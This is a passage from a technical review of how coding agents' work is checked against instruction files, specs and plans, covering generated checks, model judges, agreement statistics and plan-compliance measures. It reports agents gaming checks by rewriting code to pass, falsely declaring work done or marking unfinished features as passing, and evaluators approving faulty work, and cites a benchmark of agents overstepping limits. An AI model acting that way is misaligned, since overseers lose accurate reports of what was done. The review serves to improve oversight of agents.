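| Critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

With ContextCov, 265 of the 300 tasks ended in compliance, 64 more than with the file alone.

To find out how often the checks were wrong, Sharma had Claude Opus 4.5 judge a sample of 384 of the 5,435 flagged violations. It accepted 318 of them (82.81%). If the rest resemble the sample, about 934 violations, or roughly one in six, were false alarms. Given sampling error alone, the number could be anywhere between about 730 and 1,140.

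Sharma acknowledges that relying on one model as the judge is a weakness, but a person also reviewed the same sample for comparison. A harder problem is that this figure covers only what the checks flagged and doesn't measure how many violations they missed.

### Whether the agents really followed the rules better

The large gain in compliance is less impressive than it looks, because Sharma scored compliance with the same checks that had given ContextCov's agents feedback. Those agents could revise their work until it passed. The agents with only the instruction file in the prompt got no feedback from the checks, so they were likely to pass less often.

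Because one check wrongly flags `unittest.mock`, an agent that removes the harmless import to clear the error counts as compliant, while an agent that used pytest all along and kept the import counts as violating the rule. Breaking a rule that no check covers doesn't change an agent's score. So the result shows that agents can correct their work when a program points out a specific fault. Measuring how much better they followed what the developers meant would take a separate assessment, ideally by people who compare the patches with the original instructions without knowing which group each patch came from.

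The figure for the critic model is even more doubtful. A review that mentions violations might not help much, but it is hard to see why it would reduce compliance from 67.0% to 50.3%. The critic's row in the compliance results (151 of 300 tasks, an average of 1.01) is identical to the critic's own verdicts. The 50.3% may therefore come from those verdicts, while ContextCov's checks produced the other two figures. If so, the three figures can't be compared, and the experiment doesn't show that generated checks work better than a critic.

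Where a repository had no instruction file, Sharma generated one for the study. Sharma concedes that a generated file may not match what the maintainers want, but says it was based on the repository's structure and conventions. However, a file derived from the code mostly requires the agent to keep doing what the code already does. It is unlikely to contain the old exceptions and half-forgotten preferences that make real rules hard to check.

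Dang and colleagues' results suggest that this made a difference. They ran four models on 500 similar bug-fixing tasks from the same kind of project, but with rules that the maintainers had published. In one setting, the agents had every rule in a local file and were told to read it. In the runs that fixed the bug, they still broke an average of 6.6 rules per task. In Sharma's experiment, agents with only a file in the prompt complied in two thirds of the tasks. The comparison is loose because the models and checks differ, and Dang and colleagues also asked for commits and a pull-request description. Even so, Sharma's rules were probably much easier to follow than those of a typical mature project.

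ContextCov's agents resolved 172 tasks, and those with only the instruction file resolved 159. The difference of 13 could well be chance, particularly since Sharma compared three groups in pairs without adjusting the significance tests for multiple comparisons. The result is still useful because the false alarms apparently didn't interfere with the work on these tasks, as one might have expected them to.

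### Testing a check before relying on it

Nobody seems to have repeated Sharma's experiment. The closest comparison is *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tests a tool that learns rules from a user's corrections in conversation rather than from an instruction file. The researchers took 19 tasks from real coding sessions and had people write down 29 preferences that a good result should satisfy. Across six models, agents satisfied 54.0% of the preferences when they received the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% when they received the same rules in a more explicit form and had their work checked.

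This is better evidence that checks help, because people separately set the preferences used for scoring, and the tool built its rules from other records. But the test was small and changed two things at once, so part of the gain may come from stating more clearly when a rule applies.

Zhou and colleagues also treat unclear rules in the opposite way to Sharma. TellOnce assigns a programmatic check to a simple rule with no exceptions and a model judge to a rule that needs interpretation. If a rule is clear but no reliable check can be found, the agent only receives its text. If a rule's meaning remains ambiguous, it stays inactive and the agent doesn't see it. This avoids false alarms, but the user may believe a correction is in force when it isn't.

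Before TellOnce activates a check, it generates examples that obey the rule, examples that break it, and examples to which it doesn't apply. A separate model call labels them without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example. For "Use pytest", an example with `unittest.mock` would expose the faulty check, but only if the model generates one.

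Dang and colleagues tested their checks on similar examples, then had two software engineers independently review 150 of the 823 checks. From this sample, they estimate that 87.2% of all the checks encode their rule correctly. Most of the engineers' disagreements and most of the remaining faults involved checks that applied a rule too broadly. The figure isn't directly comparable with ContextCov's 82.81%, which is a percentage of violations, not checks. One bad check can flag hundreds of lines, so a tool with mostly correct checks may still produce mostly false alarms.

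Many useful checks are only approximations. In this work, 529 of the 823 checks are approximate in some way. For example, the rules of Django, a Python web framework, require the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense and end with a full stop. The full stop is easy to check. For the tense, the check accepts a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. On 3,661 real commit messages, its results matched a human reader's 99.6% of the time. Other checks are cruder, such as one for a rule about the licences of code copied from elsewhere. It looks only at new files in one folder, so it misses copied code anywhere else.

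A check also needs a way to report that it lacks the evidence for a verdict. Otherwise, it would count rules it couldn't evaluate as satisfied. The checks by Dang and colleagues can withhold a verdict, and they often have to. Of the general code quality rules that applied to a run, only 27% received a verdict, mainly because the rest needed a type checker or a test run in the full project environment. TellOnce similarly distinguishes "unknown" from "satisfied".

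A more cautious design restricts what the language model may write. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into rules for agents that call tools, and tests them on three kinds of customer-service task rather than on coding. Each rule either forbids a tool call while some condition holds or blocks it until the condition holds. The model must choose the condition from a fixed list of 34, each defined in code and tested in advance, and the rule keeps the original policy sentence for reference. A program can then verify in milliseconds that a rule uses only known tools and conditions. The model can still choose the wrong condition, and it can't express a rule that needs a condition missing from the list.

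### Rules that already have a tool

Before generating a check, a team should find out whether one already exists. Linters, which search source code for unwanted patterns, cover many of the style rules in instruction files. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) calls repeating such rules in AGENTS.md a mistake, because they take up the agent's context and distract it from rules that no tool enforces. A generated check for `async`/`await` would have to be very good to improve on a linter rule that other projects have used for years.

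The same goes for permission rules that block dangerous commands. Developers seem to use them far less than they could. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) reports that only about 4 to 16% of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files have a control that enforces them, depending on how strictly one counts. Neither the file nor the agent shows the developer which rules are enforced.

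## Using a language model to judge conformance

No linter can decide whether an error message helps the user, so a developer who wants to check that rule automatically has to use a language model. The same is true of some requirements about what the software does. In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) give the example of a program that should multiply two numbers but adds them. Tools that search source code for known faults find nothing, because the addition is valid code. A test would probably expose the error. Tests help less with another of their examples, a requirement that generated passwords must not follow an identifiable pattern. If the code always puts a letter first and a digit second, any single password looks fine, and a tester would have to guess the pattern to test for it. Someone who reads the code can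 see the pattern, and a model might detect it too.

### What the judge reads and returns

A model judge needs the requirement, the change, and enough of the surrounding code to make sense of the change. For the rule about error messages, the prompt might contain the line from AGENTS.md, the added and removed lines, and the function that displays errors. The answer should include a verdict, the evidence and an explanation:

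```json
{
  "requirement": "Error messages should help the user.",
  "verdict": "violated",
  "evidence": "src/auth/login.ts: showError('E_AUTH_17')",
  "explanation": "The user sees a code, not what to do next."
}
```

The quotation is useful because a program can confirm that the line exists. Whether the message is unhelpful remains the model's opinion.

Like any other check, a judge needs a way to withhold a verdict. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a third answer, "Code is Insufficient to Answer". The judge in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) has stricter instructions. It must run something, such as a throwaway script, and report the result for each requirement. If a requirement is ambiguous and the agent may have chosen the wrong interpretation, the judge must count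 the work as not done. That is a sensible default while the agent is waiting for feedback, but it can lead the judge to reject work because a requirement is vague.

Zhou, Towey and Chen use two agents. The first extracts rules from the requirements and lists passages too vague or contradictory to become rules. The second checks the code against the rules. Using Claude Opus 4.6 on requirements for in-vehicle software at the car maker NIO, they recorded 75 problems across 222 requirement items. One password policy included an example that broke the policy, and nobody had noticed the error for more than a year. The code check produced eight findings of failure or uncertainty, and the developers fixed one high-priority bug as a result. The researchers saw no false alarms among the findings they inspected, but they didn't measure how many violations went undetected.

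### Testing judges on correct and buggy programs

A language model judge can accept code that violates a requirement or reject code that meets it. Measuring both errors requires programs already known to be correct or incorrect. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses over 700 programming tasks from three public benchmarks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. An earlier version, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), reported that models often reject correct code.

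Five models received a task description and one program, without tests, and had to decide whether the program met the description. The first prompt asked only for yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first and third prompts gave these results:

| Benchmark | Prompt | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
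|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | yes or no | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| HumanEval | with explanation and fix | 0.6% | 36.0% |
| MBPP | yes or no | 6.6% | 58.5% |
| MBPP | with explanation and fix | 5.4% | 62.3% |
| QuixBugs | yes or no | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| QuixBugs | with explanation and fix | 2.5% | 50.0% |

The model rarely accepted a buggy program, but it rejected between a quarter and well over half of the correct ones. GPT-4o was even more sensitive to the prompt. Its false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 73.2% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected fewer correct programs but accepted 22.5% of the buggy QuixBugs programs under the first two prompts. Asking for more reasoning mostly made the models stricter but didn't reliably make them more accurate.

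Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. In nearly half, the complaint was that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would prove it. In another 14.1%, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the description, as a judge would if it rejected the session code for not logging each expiry.

The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. GPT-4o did this 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected the code but explained that the code was fine. Gemini did it 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it accepted the code but described a defect. A program that reads only the verdict would then reach the opposite conclusion from a developer who reads only the explanation.

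The researchers also tried using the judge's proposed fix to check its rejections. Their program runs the original code and the fixed version. If both pass the tests and behave the same way, the program treats the fix as unnecessary and changes the rejection to an acceptance. With this filter, Claude's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while its false acceptances rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%. But the filter relies on the benchmark's own tests, and a team with tests that good has little need for a judge. The exact rates are also evidently not very stable, since the same model and type of prompt gave 36.0% false rejections in the main experiment, rather than 46.0%.

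Newer models have since replaced all five, and most real changes are larger than a benchmark function. The more recent *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result on a different task, in which models searched one private repository for outdated documentation. On average, a run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found half of 47 known stale statements, and at least 93% of what a run reported was correct. The 50% may be too high, since an earlier audit by a model had found 22 of the 47.

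The difference is probably due largely to the task. This judge could choose what to report from a whole repository, whereas Jin and Chen's had to give a verdict on every function. An error rate measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on another, even with the same model.

### Why judges get it wrong

Some requirements allow several implementations, and the judge may check the code against only one of them. At NIO, a WiFi hotspot was supposed to switch off when the system was "not in use", but the requirement didn't define the phrase. The code checked a few local signs of inactivity. The judge reported with high confidence that the code didn't match the requirement, because it took "not in use" to refer to the whole system. Zhou, Towey and Chen regard the ambiguity as a defect in the requirement, which seems right, but a developer who saw only the verdict would have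 looked for a bug in the code.

Other decisions aren't visible in the code at all. Su and colleagues studied architecture decision records, short files in which a team writes down a design choice and its reasons. They extracted 1,317 decisions from 980 of these files in 109 open-source projects. For each decision, a program retrieved the five most similar code snippets, and Marco-o1, a small open model, judged whether the project complied. Three other small models then reviewed Marco-o1's answer.

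In a sample of 305 decisions, Marco-o1 was right 91.1% of the time. It found 87.6% of the violations but recognised only 68.8% of the cases that couldn't be judged from the code. Of the 92 cases that models got wrong, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, such as cloud configuration.

The accuracy may be overstated, because the people who checked the sample saw the models' answers as well as the snippets. The judge was also instructed to answer "not compliant" if none of the snippets showed the decision in use, so a team that had implemented the decision in a file the search didn't retrieve would appear to have violated it.

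A language model judge can miss the relevant line in a long input, but a short selection may leave that line out. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, judges and people disagreed mostly about runs with exceptionally long logs. The paper's hypothesis is that judges lose track of an agent's cumulative resource use.

A judge that relies on a spec drafted by the agent inherits any misreading in it, just as tests do. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that partly avoids this. One model infers the developer's intent from her conversation with the agent and from related documents, without seeing the code change. Another describes what the change does, and a third step compares the two. This can catch the agent's misreading if the developer's own words are still in the conversation,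 but the model that infers her intent can misunderstand them just as the agent did.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people, but the percentage of matching verdicts can be very misleading. In one validation sample in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction rather than code, the judge passed all 105 responses. It therefore agreed with the human labels on 102 of them, even though it missed all three responses with errors.

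Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each side answers yes. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code checkers, the judge labeled 334 of 600 items yes, and the human majority labeled 332 yes. If these labels were unrelated, both would be yes on 30.8% of items and both would be no on 19.8%, so chance agreement is 50.6%. They agreed on 92.67%, so kappa is (0.9267 − 0.5060) / (1 − 0.5060), or 0.852. For the judge that passed all 105 responses, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 102 out of 105, so kappa is zero.

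*ProjDevBench* (2026) evaluated a judge on a task closer to a conformance check, deciding whether agents' submissions broke explicit requirements. The judge matched the human majority 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.710.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common violations are. Take a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of good changes. If half of the changes are violations, its kappa is 0.85. If only 2% are, its kappa falls to about 0.40, even though its error rates are the same. This is why *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* treats low values with caution. In that paper, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation and about zero on two others, at least partly because violations were so rare.

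A variant called weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Maddila and colleagues had their system sort 118 code changes into five levels of drift, from perfect alignment to major. Its weighted kappa was high, at 0.907, but it chose the same level as the human annotator only 64.4% of the time. It put seven of the 20 changes with moderate drift at the right level. This accuracy is good enough for spotting the worst changes, but not for a rule that blocks everything from moderate drift upwards.

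No version of kappa can show that the human reviewers were right, because kappa measures their agreement with the judge and goes up if both misread the requirement in the same way.

### How many of the alarms are false

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, and 20 of them (2%) depart from the spec. The judge catches 90% of departures and wrongly flags 5% of the other changes, which would be a good result by the standards of the tests above. It correctly flags 18 departures and misses two, but it also flags 49 of the 980 changes that followed the spec, so only 27% of its 67 flags are correct.

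A judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates on HumanEval under the simplest prompt would raise about 20 correct alarms and 257 false ones. Marco-o1, the judge Su and colleagues tested, did much better, but violations were also far more common in their sample. Their published rates imply that 65 of the 305 decisions were violated and that only four of Marco-o1's 61 alarms were false. If 2% of decisions had been violated, Marco-o1 would have raised almost as many false alarms as correct ones.

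A check can be worth running even if only 27% of its alarms are real. At ten minutes each, 49 false alarms take about eight hours to review, which is worthwhile if the 18 real departures include a serious security fault. But developers may get used to dismissing the alarms. Letting the model block changes automatically would also be a mistake, particularly when an agent will rewrite good code to pass the check.

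### What a second judge adds

One remedy is to report a departure only if two judges flag it. If their errors are independent, both judges will wrongly flag the same good change 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), which leaves two or three false alarms instead of 49. However, some real departures will go unreported because only one judge flags them.

But much of the benefit disappears if both judges tend to make errors on the same changes. When each judge errs with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. With that correlation, both judges wrongly flag a good change 2.9% of the time, nearly twelve times as often as independent judges would. The table also applies this correlation to missed departures.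 Its numbers are averages, so they include decimals.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Departures caught (of 20) | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 18.0 | 49.0 | 27% |
| Both judges flag it, independent errors | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Both judges flag it, correlation 0.56 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 38% |
| Either judge flags it, independent errors | 19.8 | 95.6 | 17% |
| Either judge flags it, correlation 0.56 | 18.8 | 69.5 | 21% |

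The 0.56 correlation comes from 400 comparisons in which the judges chose the better of two answers, so it could be quite different for code and specs. Other studies have also found that judges' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole test.

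Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that errors overlap even between language models and specialised decision models. Suggested causes include shared training, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions. Unwritten conventions seem especially likely to cause shared errors with specs, since neither judge has access to a convention that is missing from both the spec and the code.

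In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models and small open ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time. When five of them joined six leading models, the majority was right on 91.5% of comparisons, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A person who knows what the team wanted would probably give a better second opinion on the 67 alarms, though she would never see the two departures that the judge missed.

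## Comparing an agent's work with its plan

The spec lets an agent meet Requirement 3 in many ways. A plan narrows the choice by listing the steps and their order, but an agent can depart from it without leaving any trace in the finished code. If one step is to write a test and watch it fail before changing anything, the final files show that the test exists but not whether it ever failed. Checking work against a plan therefore requires the trajectory as well as the result. This check is also useful halfway through the work, when it is too early to check against the spec.

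### Measuring departures

An agent can skip a step, change the order, repeat a step or add one of its own. Suppose the plan for session expiry has five steps:

```
- [ ] 1. Read how `src/auth/session.ts` handles sessions
- [ ] 2. Write a test for the 31-minute case and watch it fail
- [ ] 3. Add a last_active column to the sessions table
- [ ] 4. Update last_active on every request; end idle sessions
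- [ ] 5. Run all tests
```

The agent takes these six actions and reports that it has finished:

| Position | Action | Step in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads `session.ts` | 1 |
| 2 | adds the column | 3 |
| 3 | writes the test, which fails | 2 |
| 4 | reads `session.ts` again | 1 |
| 5 | changes the session code | 4 |
| 6 | upgrades the date library | none |

It reversed steps 2 and 3, repeated step 1, added an upgrade and skipped step 5.

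Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, propose three measures for such departures and combine them into one score. Let Φ be the set of steps (they call them phases) in the plan, m their number, and S the set of steps that occur in the trajectory, including any that aren't in the plan:

```
Phase compliance    PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|
Order compliance    POC = LIS(i1, ..., im) / m
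Phase fidelity      PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|
Plan compliance     PC  = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)
```

Here i1 is the position where the first planned step first occurs, i2 is the position where the second first occurs, and so on. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the largest number of steps whose first occurrences are in the planned order.

In the example, four of the five planned steps occur, so PPC is 0.8. Steps 1 to 4 first occur at positions 1, 3, 2 and 5. At most three of them are in the right order (steps 1, 2 and 4, for instance), so POC is 3/5, or 0.6. The upgrade is one extra kind of step, so PPF is 5/6, or 0.83. The product of these three scores is 0.4, and PC is its cube root, about 0.74.

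An agent isn't penalized for repeating step 1, because only first occurrences count. This seems right, since careful programmers also repeat steps. In one of the paper's examples, the agent patched a bug, tested the patch, edited the code again to handle corner cases and reran the test.

The score is less useful for judging how much a missing step matters. An agent's PC is 0.86 whether it skips only step 1, perhaps because the file is already in its context, or skips only step 5 and delivers the code without running the tests.

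A program also has to match each action to a step. Liu and colleagues do this automatically for broad phases such as "patch". They don't use a model judge, which they consider costly and potentially unstable. Matching actions to the steps in a developer's own plan is harder. If a step is to understand how sessions work, a program can detect that the agent opened `session.ts`, but not whether the agent understood it.

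### How four models followed a plan

Liu and colleagues applied their measures to SWE-agent, a program with which a language model fixes bugs reported on GitHub. Its system prompt contains a standard plan with four phases:

- Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
- Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: change the code.
- Validation: test the patch.

Nothing forces the model to follow this plan. The current version of the study covers 21,120 trajectories, and the detailed figures here come from an earlier version with 16,991. Each of four models attempted the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose tasks people have checked. With the standard plan, the results were:

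| Model | Bugs fixed | PC when fixed | PC when not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Successful runs by Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely than their failed runs, but a gap between 0.92 and 0.90 is too small for judging a single run. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini, the difference could be chance, and GPT-5 mini's failed runs actually followed the plan more closely than its successful ones. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on harder ones. On the hard bugs, its successful runs averaged 0.83 and its failed runs 0.68, which suggests that the plan matters more when the problem is difficult. However, the model may have fixed only a few of the hard bugs.

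Devstral-small lost points mainly for running the project's existing tests, a step the standard plan doesn't include. Liu and colleagues consider this step useful and conclude that the plan is incomplete, so the measure penalised the agent for improving on it.

The researchers then changed the plan in seven ways:

| Change | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| no plan | lower for all four models, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
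| no reproduction | lower for all four, again especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| no validation | much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| existing tests added at the start and end | lower for DeepSeek-V3, little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| summary of the changes added at the end | little change except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| patch before reproduction | from 191 to 196 for DeepSeek-V3, moderately lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
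| standard plan repeated every five steps | higher |

Much of the models' behavior stayed the same whatever the plan contained. With no plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the four phases in order. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, it usually still reproduced the bug first. Without a plan, the DeepSeek models tended to go straight from navigation to the patch. Their performance also dropped the most, even though they hadn't followed the plan particularly well when they had one.

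Liu and colleagues say that a poor plan does more harm than no plan, but their DeepSeek-R1 results are weak evidence for this. When the plan left out reproduction, the model produced malformed tool calls on 349 of the 500 bugs, and these runs ended early. The same thing happened on 413 bugs when the only change was a summary at the end, which should not make a plan poor. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have been fragile when its prompt changed, whatever the quality of the plan. GPT-5 mini's sharp decline without validation is better evidence, because it had used that phase to find and correct its own bad patches.

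The periodic reminders address a different problem, which is that the model may pay less attention to the plan as file contents and error messages accumulate after it in the trajectory. Repeating the plan reduced violations and improved success overall. DeepSeek-R1 was at least a partial exception on compliance, since its failed runs averaged 0.42 with reminders and 0.72 without. Reminders still add little enough overhead to be worth trying.

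Small differences in these results mean little. The researchers ran the standard plan three times, and DeepSeek-R1 had the same outcome in all three runs on only 287 of the 500 bugs, while GPT-5 mini did on 401. DeepSeek-V3's apparent gain of five bugs from the new order disappeared when they counted only bugs with a stable outcome. On those bugs, its success rate was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the new order.

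Models may also have seen SWE-bench Verified's bugs and fixes in training, so the researchers repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to reduce this risk. The models fixed almost none of its 266 Python bugs, so the comparison used only the 31 that at least one model had fixed with the standard plan. Compliance was 13% lower on average. Selecting bugs this way biases the sample toward the standard plan, which makes it a poor test of which plan works best.

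How much of this applies to current models is uncertain, because none of the four models tested is among the strongest available today. All the runs also used one agent program, and the plan was a general recipe for fixing bugs rather than a task list for a particular feature. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the programs built around a model contain assumptions about its weaknesses, which can become outdated as models improve. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 built applications in planned stages, one feature at a time, while Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours without those stages. Opus 4.6 still benefited from an initial planning step, because it built applications with fewer features without one.

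The finding most likely to carry over is that a model has working habits from training that compete with the plan. The percentages probably won't. To learn whether its own agent benefits from a plan, a team would have to run the agent on the same tasks several times with a plan and several times without one.

### Why a departure is weak evidence of drift

Step 4 of the example plan requires updating `last_active` on every request. While reading the code, the agent might discover that open pages poll the server, so following this step would keep idle sessions alive. A good agent would then count only the requests that a person caused and explain the change to the developer. A check against the original plan would report this change as a departure, but would give a perfect score to an agent that carried out all five steps as written, even though its sessions would never expire.

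Similarly, in the experiments, the four models together had 96 successes without a plan on bugs that the same model had failed to fix with the standard plan. Most of these were probably luck, but 31 involved bugs that the model had failed to fix in all three runs with the standard plan. Liu and colleagues read these cases and found that the plan had led the model to write an incorrect reproduction test and then change the code repeatedly to try to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. It may have remembered the fix from training, so this isn't necessarily good judgement, but following the plan clearly didn't help.

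*Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025) makes revision part of the method. The agent tries to fix a bug, turns the record of that attempt into a short plan with the main steps and limitations, and then tries again with the new plan. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of bugs fixed for several models. The gain isn't due only to a better plan, because the agent also benefits from a whole earlier attempt. But a plan written after looking at the code can contain things that nobody knew at the start.

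This is also a reason to leave details out of early plans. Anthropic instructed its planning agent to describe the product and the high-level design but not the detailed implementation, because a mistake in the details would carry through to the code. Another option is to check the plan before the agent starts. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that reviews and refines plans for Jules, the company's coding agent, when no person will approve them. Google reports that task failure rates fell by 9.5%.

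A departure from the plan is much stronger evidence of drift when the step matters for its own sake. If the plan requires a database backup before the migration, skipping the backup is a fault even if the migration succeeds. The same is true of deploying without asking a person's permission when the plan requires it. A team could mark such steps as mandatory and check the trajectory only for those, which would produce far fewer alarms than checking every step.

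### Plan and progress files for long runs

SWE-agent's standard plan stays the same throughout a run. For work that lasts hours, the laboratories recommend files that the agent updates as it goes, partly so that a new session can continue where the last one stopped.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two failures in such work. An agent would try to build a whole application at once and run out of context with a feature half finished. Or a later session would look around, see that much already existed, and declare the job done. In Anthropic's solution, the first session prepares a script that starts the application, a log called `claude-progress.txt` and a list of features, all marked as failing. For a clone of the claude.ai chat application, the list had more than 200 features. An entry for the login application could look like this:

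```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "An idle user has to log in again",
  "steps": [
    "Log in and open the home page",
    "Wait 31 minutes",
    "Request another page",
    "Check that the login page appears"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

In each later session, the agent reads the log and the Git history, makes some progress and leaves an update for the next session. When a feature works, the agent changes `passes` to `true`. JR Academy, which teaches this scheme, treats the rest of the list as immutable so that an agent can't finish sooner by dropping a feature. AI Engineer (2026) reports from a conference talk that Anthropic's team chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it than other formats.

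OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives the agent much more freedom. `PLANS.md` contains instructions for writing plans, and a line in AGENTS.md tells the agent when to write one. Each plan, called an ExecPlan, must be complete enough for a reader who is new to the project and has only the plan and the current code. A very similar `PLANS.md` has enabled Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. *The ExecPlan Pattern* (2026) mentions a four-file variant that ran for 25 hours and produced about 30,000 lines of code. These figures show how long an agent can keep working, but not how much of the result was what somebody wanted.

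Four sections of an ExecPlan are mandatory, and the agent keeps all of them up to date. The table lists them after the two fields in Anthropic's scheme, with evidence that could confirm each entry:

| What the agent updates | What it records | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| `passes` | whether a feature works | carrying out the listed steps in the running application |
| `claude-progress.txt` | what each session did | the Git history |
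| Progress | finished and remaining work, with timestamps | the code, test results and trajectory |
| Surprises & Discoveries | unexpected behaviour, with evidence | running the same command again |
| Decision Log | each decision, its reason, date and author | a person who knows what the team wanted |
| Outcomes & Retrospective | results, gaps and lessons | the original purpose of the plan |

The agent may also change the steps. OpenAI requires it to keep every section consistent with the change and to add a note at the bottom that explains what changed and why. A check against only the latest version of the plan would miss most departures, because the agent has already updated the plan to match what it did. It makes more sense to compare the trajectory with the first version and look for departures that the Decision Log doesn't explain. If the agent in the login example had recorded why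 it stopped counting automatic requests, the developer could accept the change in a few seconds. The developer would also notice an unexplained upgrade of the date library.

The log is still the agent's own account, and a model can write a convincing reason for a bad decision. OpenAI also tells the agent to resolve ambiguities itself and not to ask the user for next steps. The agent needs these instructions to work alone for seven hours, but a misunderstanding in the first hour may go unnoticed until somebody reads the log, which may explain it plausibly.

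### Confirming that a step is done

An agent may mistakenly mark unfinished work as done by ticking a box or setting `passes` to `true`. JR Academy gives the example of unit tests that pass while the user can't complete the task in the application. In the next session, the agent relies on that mark and builds on a feature that doesn't work.

Anthropic addressed this problem in a March 2026 follow-up. Agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was obviously mediocre. Anthropic therefore split the work into three roles. A planner expands a short request into a product spec, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree on a "contract" that defines what counts as done. One stage, which covered the level editor of a game-making program, had 27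 criteria. If the result falls below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the stage fails and the generator gets a report of what went wrong.

In a later test with Opus 4.6, the task was to build a music production program that runs in the browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The generator tested its work before handing it over. The evaluator then found that users couldn't move clips on the timeline, although the spec explicitly required it. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound from the microphone. A check that only looked for a record button, or for a tick beside "audio recording", would have missed this.

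In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions until the grading seemed reasonable. It still missed bugs in parts of the application that it hadn't explored thoroughly.

This evidence comes from a few demonstrations by the company that sells the model, and it doesn't include a count of the false completion marks the evaluator caught or missed. For the game maker, the arrangement also cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, though the single agent's game didn't respond to input. Anthropic found that with Opus 4.6, a separate evaluator was often unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably alone.

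For many steps, a much simpler check is enough. A program can run the tests and set the `passes` mark from the result, so the agent never writes it. OpenAI recommends something similar for moving old code to a new system. One of the planning documents describes how to check that the behaviour hasn't changed, so the old program provides a standard that the agent didn't write.

New features have no old program to be compared with. In Anthropic's game maker, the evaluator judged the work by a standard from a planner, which had turned one sentence into 16 features, much as in Grabowski's project. When the engineer played the finished game, his character got stuck at a wall too high to jump over.

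## How accurate instruction files are and how they become outdated

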